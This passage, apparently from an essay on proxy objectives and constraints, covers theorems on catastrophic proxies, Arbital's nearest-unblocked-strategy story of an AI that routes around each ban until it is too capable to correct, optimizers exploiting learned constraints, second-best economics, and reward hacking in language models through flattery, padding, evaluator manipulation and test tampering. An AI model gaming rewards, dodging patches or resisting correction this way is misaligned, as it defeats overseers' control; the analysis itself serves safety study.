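| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states but wrongly ranks the crash first. One optimizer that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k·g), where k is its optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. If all four states start equally likely, expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.26 at k = 10 and practically 0 at k = 100.

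Their Theorem 4.1 gives the general result for a finite number of states. Let β be the largest share of states on which the designers allow g to differ from f, and assume that people don't value all states equally and rate none at 1. A catastrophic proxy then passes the test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A single error is enough, because a proxy that matches f everywhere except the worst state, which it rates at 1, is catastrophic. Any stricter test would allow no errors, so only f could pass. With ten switches, the designers would have to get all 1,024 configurations right.

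Theorem 4.2 covers the case where people rate some states at 1 and use at least three different values overall. For a catastrophic proxy to be possible, the allowed share of errors must then be at least (m + 1) divided by the number of states, where m is the number of perfect states. Since no value can exceed 1, an optimizer could still choose any perfect state that the proxy also scores at 1. A catastrophic proxy must therefore give the wrong value to every perfect state as well as the worst one. If people rated the outcome where both trains go straight at 1.0 instead of 0.9, the threshold at the junction would rise from a quarter of the states to half.

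The junction also shows how little a high correlation can guarantee. If a human signaller sometimes turned one train but never both, the two columns in the records would match exactly, giving a correlation of 1. An agent that maximizes its own column would still crash the trains. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the signaller never causes a crash.

With continuous states, even a strict test lets catastrophic proxies through. In this version, Cross and colleagues let a state be a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and both value functions are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. A proxy passes if the probability that it differs from f by more than a tolerance α is less than β, for states that the designers sample at random from some probability density. Theorem 5.1 says that for every f, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, a catastrophic proxy passes.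 The construction has four steps:

1. Pick a worst state b, where f is 0, and any other state a.
2. Trim f slightly at the top and bottom so that it runs from λ to 1 − λ, where λ is at most half of α. Every change is smaller than α, and the function no longer reaches 1 anywhere.
3. Add a thin spike that rises to 1 at b, and another that drops to 0 at a, since value functions must reach both ends of the scale.
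4. Narrow the spikes until the chance of sampling a state inside either of them is below β.

The resulting proxy has its only maximum at b, the worst state, so an optimizer concentrates on states near b as its power grows without limit. Suppose that states are points on a line from 0 to 1, the designers sample them evenly, α is 0.02 and β is 0.01. If neither a nor b is at an end of the line, spikes that extend 0.002 on each side cover 0.8 percent of it, and everywhere else the proxy is within 0.01 of the truth. Testing the worst state would expose this proxy, but it would not expose a proxy with a spike at a state that is only nearly as bad.

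Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited power, so an optimizer of modest power would tend to miss a very thin spike. Estimating how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy requires a probability distribution over the value functions that training can produce. One candidate gives simpler functions a higher probability, in line with evidence that machine-learning models tend towards simple functions. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small.

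## Hard constraints and the boundary of what is allowed

Most of the results so far concern proxies with no added constraint or penalty. A hard constraint doesn't change the proxy, so the optimizer gains nothing by staying further from the forbidden outcomes than the constraint requires. In simple models, it usually stops exactly at the boundary of what is allowed.

### Why the constraint binds

The proof assumes that the feasible set is *convex*, meaning that every outcome on a straight line between two feasible outcomes is also feasible. It also assumes that the proxy is *concave*, meaning that along such a line, the score never falls below a straight-line interpolation between the scores at the two ends. Maximizing clicks in the three-attribute example meets both assumptions. Suppose a rule forbids every outcome that would be optimal without it, and call one of those outcomes s₀.

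1. Suppose that the best permitted outcome, s₁, is not on the rule's boundary.
2. Move a very short way from s₁ towards s₀. The new outcome is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and it is permitted because s₁ had some room around it.
3. s₀ has a higher proxy score than s₁, so by concavity the short move raises the score.
4. Then s₁ was not the best permitted outcome after all.

The best permitted outcome lies on the boundary, so the constraint binds. A recommender that maximizes clicks without a constraint ends at (10, 0, 0). Suppose the designer now requires quality, y, to be at least 5. The recommender provides exactly that minimum, which takes 25 units of the budget, and spends the other 75 on clicks. It ends at (8.66, 5, 0), with nothing for community well-being. True utility rises from 10 to 13.66 but is still below the 15 at the start.

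Each constraint in such a problem has an associated number, its Lagrange multiplier. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, shows that most convex problems satisfy *complementary slackness* at the optimum, meaning that each constraint's multiplier times its slack is 0. A constraint with slack left at the optimum therefore has a multiplier of 0. For example, a recommender that maximizes x + y ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0) without a floor on quality, so a floor of 5 has a slack of 2.07 and doesn't change the solution.

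A positive multiplier equals the rate at which the best score rises as the constraint loosens, which is called the constraint's *shadow price*. If quality must be at least c, the maximum number of clicks is √(100 − c²), and lowering c slightly raises it at a rate of c/√(100 − c²). At c = 5 this rate is 5/8.66, or 0.577 clicks per unit of quality. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrates the name with a firm that makes several goods and has a limited stock of some input. The multiplier on that input is the most the firm should pay per unit for a little more.

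The shadow price is exact only for tiny changes to the floor, but in a convex problem it also bounds the effect of larger ones. Loosening the floor by one unit gains at most 0.577 clicks (the actual gain is 0.505), and tightening it by one unit loses at least 0.577 (the actual loss is 0.66).

| Floor under quality | Clicks | True utility | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.54 | 12.54 | 0.314 |
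| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 | 0.577 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 2.06 |

True utility counts a unit of quality and a unit of clicks equally, so raising the quality floor increases true utility as long as the shadow price (the clicks lost per extra unit of quality) is below 1. Above 1, the lost clicks outweigh the gain in quality. A designer who can't write down true utility can still judge whether one more unit of quality is worth 0.577 clicks, which is much easier.

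### The nearest unblocked strategy

The floor under quality works on a fixed and fully known set of outcomes, whereas Arbital's argument concerns an agent whose options keep growing. In its story of an AI that maximizes happiness, each penalty works until the AI becomes a little more capable and thinks of something new. After the programmers penalize it for administering drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty on persuasion, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

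Arbital expects this pattern under three preconditions:

- The agent searches for whatever serves its goal, so if a ban blocks one option, the search may find a similar option that serves the goal for the same reason.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to be sure that they have described every relevant alternative. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense, because a designer who bans the center square can check that no other square plays like the center.
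- The agent has no complete specification of what people value in the domain. A chess program does have one, since the rules define a win exactly, and so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play.

The three-attribute example doesn't meet the richness precondition, because the designer knows every feasible outcome and none that meets the floor is bad for quality.

Arbital supports the argument with human behavior. After a law bans a profitable strategy, people often move to a similar one just outside the letter of the law, as taxpayers do when they stop just short of a threshold. Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms. It also argues that a short word can stand for a complicated category. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is very irregular. An instruction such as "make people happy, but not in any bad way" would be enough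 for an agent that already knew everything people count as bad. For any other agent, a handful of patches or labeled examples probably won't cover the category.

One commenter on the page accepts most of this but thinks sensible people will mostly work on other designs, because maximizing something and ruling out a few bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty looks "totally doomed". The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options even if their designers intended otherwise. Both expect a patched maximizer to fail, but they disagree about what capable AI systems will be like.

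### How near is the nearest option?

Arbital claims that the next-best option may be very similar to the banned one. The LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* makes the stronger claim that the AI will often pick a strategy as close as possible to the banned one.

For example, if each option is a number s with a reward of −(s − 10)², the reward is highest at s = 10, where it is 0. If the designer bans everything strictly between 8 and 12, the optimizer moves to 8 or 12, the permitted options closest to 10, where the reward is −4.

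Suppose the reward also has a second, lower peak, so that it is the larger of −(s − 10)² and −1 − (s − 3)². Without a ban, the best option is still 10. With the ban, the edges of the banned region are worth −4 but s = 3 is worth −1, so the optimizer chooses 3, far from either edge. The proof that the constraint binds doesn't apply, because a reward with two peaks is not concave, and a short step from 3 towards 10 lowers the reward.

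The optimizer's choice also depends on the width of the ban. If the designer bans only the options between 9.5 and 10.5, the edges are worth −0.25 and the optimizer stays beside the ban. It moves to the second peak only when the ban extends more than 1 unit on each side of 10. Widening a ban for safety may therefore push the optimizer to an option that nobody has examined.

If the reward depends only on the distance from the old optimum and falls as that distance grows, the new optimum is the closest permitted point, called the *projection* of the old optimum onto the permitted set. Other rewards can give the same result. For example, the recommender maximizes clicks rather than closeness, but its new optimum, (8.66, 5, 0), is still the closest permitted outcome to the old one, (10, 0, 0).

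Even when the reward has only one peak, the highest-reward permitted point can differ from the one closest to the old optimum if the reward falls faster in some directions than in others. Suppose an option is a pair (a, b) with a reward of −(a² + 100b²), and a new rule requires a + b to be at least 1. The old optimum is (0, 0), and the closest permitted point is (0.5, 0.5), with a reward of −25.25. The highest-reward permitted point is about (0.99, 0.01), with a reward of about −0.99. It is also on the boundary, but about 40 percent further from the old optimum.

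An optimizer thus looks for the allowed option that loses the least reward, and that option may look nothing like the banned one. In the last step of Arbital's story, for example, altering people's brains resembles giving them heroin in its effect on happiness but in little else. Someone who checked only the options that look like the last failure could miss it.

### When the line is in the wrong place

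Ending up on the boundary is bad if the designer drew it in the wrong place. Suppose the recommender's measure of quality reads 0.5 too high. If the recommender ended well above the floor, actual quality would still meet it. On the boundary, measured quality is 5 but actual quality is 4.5, which is below the floor by the full size of the error.

Errors that differ from one option to the next are more dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos are harmful, and every harmful video attracts more clicks than any harmless one. A classifier blocks 95 of the harmful videos and none of the harmless ones, so 99.5 percent of its labels are correct. It lets through 905 videos, 5 of them harmful, so a permitted video picked at random has a 1 in 181 chance of being harmful. A recommender that picks the permitted video with the most clicks will pick a harmful one every time.

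Engineers face this problem when they know a physical limit only from data. They train a model to predict an outcome, such as a reactor's output, then use an optimizer to find the cheapest design whose predicted output is high enough. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that optimizers systematically exploit small errors in the learned constraint because they push toward extreme points. The chosen design often violates the real constraint as a result.

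The usual protection is a safety margin, which requires the prediction to clear the limit by some extra amount. Conformal prediction sets the margin by comparing predictions with true values on a random sample the model was not trained on. The engineer picks a margin large enough to cover the error in, for instance, 90 percent of cases.

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such margins on simulations of three systems. They trained models of each constraint, let an optimizer choose designs for 1,000 randomly drawn objectives per system, and checked every chosen design against the simulator.

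| System and requirement | Violations without a margin | Violations with a 90 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor, minimum benzene output | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant, minimum product flow | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network, minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margins covered between 88.9 and 94.0 percent of random inputs, in line with the conformal prediction guarantee, but they barely changed the designs that the optimizer chose. In a further experiment on the reactor and the plant, coverage of the chosen designs fell below 90 percent in 26 of 30 runs and was 17 percent in the worst run.

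To test whether the models were simply inaccurate near the boundary, Thind and colleagues also measured coverage at random inputs as close to the boundary as the chosen designs. In almost every run, the margin covered these inputs better than the chosen designs, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so most of the loss of coverage came from the optimizer's selection. Coverage returned when they added a term to the objective that pulled the optimizer towards a safe interior point. With the strongest pull, the margin covered every chosen design in 28 of the 30 runs.

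They also prove that coverage on random inputs alone guarantees nothing about the chosen design. In their example, a design is a pair of numbers (u, v) between 0 and 1, and the real rule is u + v ≤ 1. The learned rule ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1. The model's error is then exactly u, so covering 90 percent of random designs takes a margin of about 0.9, which tightens the learned rule to v ≤ 0.1. An optimizer that prefers large values of both numbers picks (1, 0.1), which breaks the real rule with a total of 1.1. With 99 percent coverage it picks (1, 0.01) and still breaks the rule. The share of violations equals the share of objectives that favor a large u. However, the theorem doesn't account for the size of the violations. Without a margin, the optimizer would choose (1, 1) and exceed the limit by 1. The two margins cut the excess to 0.1 and 0.01, which could matter a great deal in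 a water network.

Ovalle and colleagues offer a guarantee for chosen designs, but it assumes that, among designs that are truly acceptable, passing the learned constraint is independent of whether the margin covers the error. That assumption is doubtful when an optimizer selects the designs. They report that their method consistently met its targets in their own experiments. When Thind and colleagues ran it with different learned models and objectives, they found violations in 33, 34 and 44 percent of cases on the three systems.

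### What a safety margin costs and buys

In the recommender example, a designer who suspects an error of up to 0.5 in the quality measure can require a measured quality of 5.5. If the measure reads 0.5 too high, actual quality is 5, as intended. If the measure is accurate, actual quality is 5.5 and clicks fall from 8.66 to 8.35. The shadow price puts this loss at about 0.5 × 0.577, or 0.29 clicks, slightly below the actual 0.31. The unneeded margin raises true utility to 13.85 because the original floor was too low. If the floor were already 7.07 or higher, an unneeded margin would lower true utility.

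Robust optimization is a branch of mathematics that builds such margins into the problem. The designer specifies the values that the uncertain data might take, and the solution must satisfy the constraints for all of them. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) say that, as a rough rule, a larger set of possible values gives more protection and a lower score. Their example is an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and cash, balancing expected return against the chance of a loss. When future returns followed the historical data exactly, the optimal portfolios lowered the chance of a loss by at most 2 to 3 percent compared with the better robust ones. When they randomly altered each return by up to 2 percent, one of the robust methods always did better than the supposedly optimal one. This was a single random trial, though they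 call the result typical.

The diet problem, which asks for the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient, has a similar trade-off. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) gives a version that allows for apples with more or less vitamin C than expected. The robust diet costs somewhat more than the standard one but keeps vitamin C intake within an acceptable error despite this variation.

Widening the margin until it covers the optimizer's choices can worsen the objective value. When Thind and colleagues raised the coverage target from 90 to 99 percent, one type of model finally covered the chosen designs, but the objective values were 20 to 26 percent worse. The other type, a neural network, still fell short.

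They propose testing a margin on the designs that the optimizer actually returns. For each candidate margin, the optimizer solves 300 new problems and the simulator checks the answers. If at most 19 answers break the real constraint, the margin passes, which certifies a violation rate of no more than 12 percent. On fresh problems, none of the 22 certified margins they rechecked had a violation rate above 5 percent, while the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13 and 20 percent. One such test took 1,800 simulator checks, most of them to choose the margin's shape. The certificate applies only to the optimizer and mix of objectives that were tested, so changing either requires a new test. An agent whose options keep expanding, like the one in Arbital's story, would need repeated tests.

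### Lists of bans and lists of permissions

Arbital recommends letting an AI choose only among approved kinds of strategy, instead of letting it choose anything that isn't on a list of bans. The same idea appeared earlier in computer security. A 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, excerpted in Levchenko's course slides *Principles* (2017), advises basing access to computer files on permission rather than exclusion. They credit the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

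They argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to deny access to someone who should have it, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of exclusions tends to give access to someone who should not have it, which may go unnoticed in normal use. On a video site, a creator whose harmless video never appears in recommendations will probably complain, but a harmful video that the classifier missed may collect clicks without anyone reporting it.

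A list of permitted options also excludes options the designer did not foresee, whereas a list of banned options allows them. In the example with two peaks, the ban on options between 8 and 12 let the optimizer jump to 3. Suppose the designer had instead examined the options from 6.5 to 7.5, found them acceptable and permitted only those. The optimizer would choose 7.5, with a reward of −6.25 instead of −1. The reward is lower because the list excludes options that nobody has checked, some of which may be good. A recommender restricted to reviewed videos, for instance, would leave out this morning's news until someone had reviewed it.

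A list of permissions also has a boundary, and 7.5 is on that boundary. If the designer wrongly approved some options, the optimizer will tend to pick them whenever they score well. Permission lists therefore help most with options nobody thought of, and much less with options somebody misjudged.

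## Constraining some omitted attributes and not others

Requiring quality to be at least 5 moved the click-maximizing recommender from (10, 0, 0) to (8.66, 5, 0). Community well-being, z, did not fall, because the recommender had already driven it to 0. Constraining one omitted attribute can shift damage to another only if the optimizer has not already driven the other to its minimum. We call this shift *displacement*.

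Suppose that the company needs only 8.25 clicks to satisfy its advertisers. The system stops there, having taken equally from quality and well-being, at (8.25, 4, 4), where true utility is 16.25. Now the designer requires a quality of at least 5, the same floor that helped the extreme optimizer. The clicks use 68 units of the budget and quality uses 25, which leaves 7 for well-being. Well-being therefore falls from 4 to 2.65, and true utility falls to 15.89. A quality floor of 5.66 would use everything the clicks leave over, putting well-being at 0 and true utility at 13.90.

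### Moving the damage

A factory makes 10 units of output, each worth 2 to society. Every unit leaves one unit of waste, which the factory can pour into a river or pump into the ground. Its objective omits the cleanliness of the river, y, and of the groundwater, z. A unit of waste causes a harm of 1 in the river and 3 in the ground. Pumping costs the factory 0.1 more per unit than pouring, an amount small enough to leave out of true utility.

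| Rule for the river | Waste in the river | Waste in the ground | Value of output | Harm | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| At most 5 units | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No waste | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The unpatched factory gains nothing by polluting the groundwater as long as the river takes all its waste, so z stays clean until somebody protects y. This is consistent with Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, even though the theorem may seem to predict ruined groundwater, because their proof requires an agent that gains something by lowering each omitted attribute.

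The size of the loss is easy to derive. Let h_y and h_z be the harm per unit of waste in the river and in the ground. If a patch keeps b units out of the river and the factory pumps all of them into the ground, true utility changes by

b · (h_y − h_z).

If output is unchanged, the patch does harm if and only if the substitute does more harm than what it replaces. If replacing one unit of y takes k units of z, this condition is k · h_z > h_y.

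Displacement can still leave things better overall. If the two harms are swapped, so that river waste does 3 and ground waste 1, the ban raises true utility from −10 to 10 even though every unit of waste moves. Designers often patch the damage they have noticed, and if they notice the worst damage first, the substitute will tend to be milder. This reasoning is weaker for harms like polluted groundwater, which may take years to show up in a well. A designer who doesn't know h_z can use its expected value in the formula, since each unit of h_z adds the same amount, b, to the loss. With the original harms, the ban raises true utility on average only if the expected harm of the substitute is below 1.

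The shadow price is a poor guide here. In the recommender example, it measured how many clicks the designer would lose for one more unit of quality. With the river capped at 5 units, tightening the cap by one more unit lowers the factory's objective by only 0.1, but it lowers true utility by 2. The shadow price is low because the factory has a close substitute for the river, so a very low shadow price on a patch is a reason to look for whatever the agent is using instead.

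### When output falls

So far the factory has replaced every blocked unit. Let s be the share that it replaces, and suppose it gives up making the rest. Write v for the value of a unit of output. Before the patch, each blocked unit contributed v − h_y to true utility. Afterwards a share s contributes v − h_z and the remainder contributes nothing. The change per blocked unit is

h_y − s · h_z − (1 − s) · v.

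The patch helps if the harm it blocks exceeds the average of the substitute's harm and the value of the lost output, weighted by how often each occurs.

With the original numbers this is −1 − s, which is negative whatever the factory does. If the factory shuts down altogether, true utility is 0. That is much better than −10, but the ban still leaves true utility below the original 10, because output made with river waste had positive net value.

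If the harm of river waste is raised to 2.5, still below the 3 for groundwater, the unpatched factory produces a true utility of 20 − 25 = −5. A ban with full replacement gives −10, as before. But if the factory goes on making only 2 units, true utility is 4 − 6 = −2, which is better than without the ban. The ban breaks even when the factory keeps half its output. When the substitute is more harmful than what the patch blocks, a fall in output can make the patch beneficial only if the original output did more harm than good.

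How far output falls depends on the agent's costs. If a unit brings in 2 and pumping costs 0.1 more than pouring, the factory will keep producing, but it will stop if pumping costs more than the unit brings in. A patch is therefore most likely to shift harm elsewhere when the alternative costs the agent almost nothing extra.

Whether one patch is worthwhile depends on which others are in place. A ban on pumping, for example, would have no effect alone, since the unpatched factory doesn't pump. Added to the cap of 5 units on the river, it cuts output to 5 and raises true utility from 0 to 5. Added to the complete river ban, it closes the factory and raises true utility from −10 to 0.

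### The theory of the second best

Economists ran into this problem in the 1950s while studying tariffs. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an economy can't satisfy all the conditions for an ideal allocation of goods, satisfying as many as possible isn't necessarily best. Many economists had believed that it was.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates their mathematics from its economic setting. There are n variables, an objective F to maximize and a constraint G = 0. Write F₁ for the rate at which F rises with the first variable, and so on. At the best point, every pair of variables satisfies a balance condition such as

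F₁ / Fₙ = G₁ / Gₙ.

The left side is the rate at which the objective trades one variable for the other, and the right side is the rate at which the constraint does. In the three-attribute recommender these conditions reduce to x = y = z. Now suppose that something makes the condition fail for one pair, so that F₁/Fₙ is stuck at k times G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Maximizing F with this extra constraint gives new balance conditions for all the other pairs, each with a correction factor that in general isn't 1. In Lipsey and Lancaster's words, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable." (The Paretian conditions are the balance conditions for an ideal allocation.)

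Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls their tariff example. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z at fixed prices. X is untaxed and Z carries a duty that nobody can change, so people buy too much X and too little Z. The obvious advice is to abolish the duty on Y. But the best duty on Y depends on what people buy it with:

- If Y goes with X, the best duty on Y is higher than the duty on Z, since it discourages purchases of X as well.
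- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best duty lies between zero and the duty on Z.
- If Y goes with Z, the best duty is negative. Subsidizing Y draws people back to Z.

The factory example has the same structure. If a regulator could charge for each kind of waste at the rate of its harm, 1 for the river and 3 for the ground, the factory would use the river and true utility would be 10. If nobody can meter the groundwater, a river charge of 1 still matches the harm of river waste, but it sends all the waste underground. The best river charge is then anything below 0.1.

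The theorem is easy to overstate. Schwarz, a philosopher, points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that it concerns the ratios between quantities and requires those quantities to interact. If people value basic goods separately, and more of each is always better, he thinks the best achievable state may well be the one closest to the ideal. This is a reasonable argument for aiming close to the ideal when the designer picks the outcome, but it is weaker when an agent does. In the factory example, the true utility is a plain sum, so people value the river and the groundwater separately, but the ban still backfires because the factory's own choice links the two.

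The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that the ideal rules remain the best policy for someone who can't tell which way the interactions run. Suppose that welfare falls with the square of the distance between a tax and its best setting, which is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below the ideal-world rate. Keeping that rate loses 1. Raising it by 0.5 loses either 0.25 or 2.25, or 1.25 on average. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that this argument favors whatever tax is already in place, since the calculation gives the same result at any starting rate. He also rejects its assumption that losses grow ever faster. If they did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the welfare of a whole country to nothing. If losses instead level off, a small move from the current rate may raise welfare on average, so there's no general presumption either way.

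So neither "fix what you can" nor "leave it alone" holds as a general rule for patches. Lipsey advises using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgment to look for improvements in the particular case. For the factory, that would mean finding out where else the waste could go.

### Paying for one task out of two

A patch can also add a reward for something the objective left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who can measure some of an employee's tasks but not others. They wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even though performance pay seems to work.

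Their leading example is a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they assume nothing can measure. Teachers are willing to do some of both without a bonus. Let b₁ be the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills and b₂ the value of one more unit on thinking. Let d be the number of units of effort that the teacher withdraws from thinking for each unit added to basic skills. If the tests measured effort on basic skills perfectly, the best bonus per unit would be

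b₁ − d · b₂.

In the paper, d appears as a ratio of second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort. With b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 3, a teacher who withdraws half a unit (d = 1/2) should get a bonus of 0.5, well below the 2 that basic skills are worth. At d = 2/3 the best bonus is 0, and above that it is negative. If teachers can lower scores at no cost, a negative bonus would only give them a reason to do so, so zero is the sensible choice. If tests are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

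The formula restates the factory's condition, subtracting the harm an incentive does through displacement from the good it does directly. It also covers the opposite case. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach thinking, d would be negative and the best bonus would exceed 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives an extreme version. A homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality is measurable and whose care and courtesy are not. The contractor's cost depends only on total attention, and the contractor is happy to supply a certain amount, say 10 hours, without any incentive. The job is worthless without care. Take its value to be √(t₁ · t₂), where t₁ is the time spent on care and t₂ the time spent on punctuality. The proof compares three contracts:

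1. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the 10 hours are divided and follows instructions. A split of 5 and 5 gives a value of 5.
2. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour of punctuality pays and an hour of care doesn't. The contractor gives no time to care, and the value is 0.
3. With a penalty for punctuality, the contractor spends no time on it. In this example, the value is again 0.

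So the best contract has no incentive, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why commercial building contracts often reward timely completion while home remodeling contracts seldom do. Commercial work is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and so would void the deadline.

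The proposition assumes a contractor who does decent work for a fixed wage. A recommender that maximizes clicks, by contrast, already has a strong incentive to ignore everything else. Adding a reward for one omitted attribute can hardly make it neglect the others more if they are already at their minimum values. For such an agent, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies more to the strength of the original incentive than to the added reward.

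They also treat prohibitions as an alternative to pay, since an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing activities less attractive. They predict that firms will restrict personal business at work most severely where useful work is hardest to measure, so a bureaucrat on a fixed wage will face stricter limits than a salesperson on commission. In the factory example, this favors restricting the uses that compete with the unmeasured attribute. A river ban has the opposite effect because it makes the ground more attractive.

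Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this literature to AI systems. They compare a reward function to an employment contract and list reasons why both leave things out. Nobody can think of every contingency, writing more terms takes effort, and some terms can't be verified by a court or implemented by a programmer. Some omissions are deliberate, since a contract or a reward may work better without a term that its author could easily have included. Citing the multitask results, they note that adding a term for an easily measured action can distort the actions that nobody can measure. A longer list of constraints is therefore not necessarily better.

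They place more hope in the law and custom surrounding a contract, which supply implied terms and so let human contracts work despite their gaps. They propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way. A manager told that the river is off limits could probably work out that the owner wouldn't want the groundwater poisoned either, but the factory in the example can't make that inference.

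### Nursing homes and their report cards

There is also empirical evidence of displacement. Lu (2012) studied the Nursing Home Quality Initiative in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*. This American policy made nursing homes disclose their scores on some measures of quality but not others. After it began, scores improved on the reported measures and deteriorated on the unreported ones. Consumer demand also became sensitive to the reported scores, which gave the homes a reason to improve them.

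Lu found no evidence that the homes had reduced their inputs to quality. This fits better with staff shifting their attention from unreported to reported care than with managers cutting spending. The attention explanation is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an agent with limited attention gives more of it to the tasks that are rewarded.

The policy could still have been good for residents. By the displacement condition, that depends on whether the improvements on reported measures were worth more than the losses elsewhere. Knowing which scores rose and which fell isn't enough to determine this. The gains may have outweighed the losses if the government chose to publish the measures that matter most.

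In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes responded to this pressure as strongly as for-profit homes, even though nonprofits have no owners who profit from extra demand. Their quality improved on the dimensions that the report cards disclosed and worsened on the less disclosed ones, so their mission apparently didn't prevent the decline.

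Effort can also shift toward the times when it is measured. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on nursing home inspections, finds that homes respond strongly on several core dimensions of care during an inspection, and that nearly all of these responses drop as soon as it ends. Here the unmeasured attribute is care on an ordinary day. The inspection ratings probably overstate quality, but they still help predict which homes are better.

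### Length and flattery in language models

The same question has arisen more recently with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the ways models exploit such rewards. The most common is to exaggerate surface features that go along with high scores, such as long answers, flattery, politeness and tidy formatting. They argue that ad hoc patches won't be enough, because a single score compresses many human values and leaves many features to exploit.

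A small model suggests that whether a length penalty increases flattery depends on how developers limit drift from the reference model. Suppose length and flattery are measured in standard deviations above the reference model's average, and the reward model gives 4 points per unit of length and 3 per unit of flattery. Suppose also that the two features are independent and normally distributed in the reference model's answers, and that training shifts only their averages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of drift, is then half the sum of the squared shifts. A length penalty of 4 points per unit cancels the reward for length.

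| How training limits drift | Length and flattery before | Length and flattery after |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of drift costs 1 point | 4 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| Total drift may not exceed 12.5 | 4 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Each unit costs 1 point, and the features have a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 and 5 | 1.5 and 3 |

In the first row, discouraging length doesn't increase flattery, because the penalty per unit of drift stays the same and the gain from flattery already equaled it. In the second row, shorter answers free part of a fixed allowance, which the model uses for more flattery, just as the recommender used its freed budget to get more clicks. In the third row, longer answers tend to be more flattering to begin with, so discouraging length also reduces flattery.

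These numbers are invented, and real features are more numerous and not normally distributed. Still, the example suggests that developers who compare models trained with and without a length penalty should measure flattery and other features in both, and should say whether they held constant the penalty per unit of drift or the total amount of drift. Otherwise, two careful experiments could reach opposite conclusions.

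How harmful the substitute behavior is matters as much as how much of it there is. Wang and colleagues describe a progression in which stronger optimization takes models from padding and flattery to fabricated reasoning, and then to manipulating the evaluator or tampering with the tests. They present this as a pattern across many studies, which doesn't show that blocking one trick causes the next. If it does, a length penalty could replace padding with something much worse, and a check on answer length alone would show an improvement.

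## Finite penalties and the weight at which they act as hard constraints

A penalty puts a price on breaking a rule, so an agent that maximizes its reward will break the rule whenever doing so is worth more than the price. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modeled offenders in this way. Let G be the gain from an offense, P the fine and p the probability that the authorities detect it. A *risk-neutral* offender, who cares only about the average result, breaks the rule if

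G > p · P.

Suppose a factory saves 2,000 by dumping a load of waste, the fine is 5,000 and inspectors catch 30 percent of offenders. The expected fine is 1,500, so the factory dumps the waste. It would stop if inspectors caught half of all offenders or if the fine rose to 8,000. A smaller expected fine may deter an owner who dislikes risk. If the owner has 6,000 and values wealth by its square root, a one-in-four chance of a 7,600 fine is enough, although the expected fine of 1,900 is less than the 2,000 saved. Software that maximizes an average reward is risk-neutral, so its designer can't count on risk aversion to strengthen a penalty.

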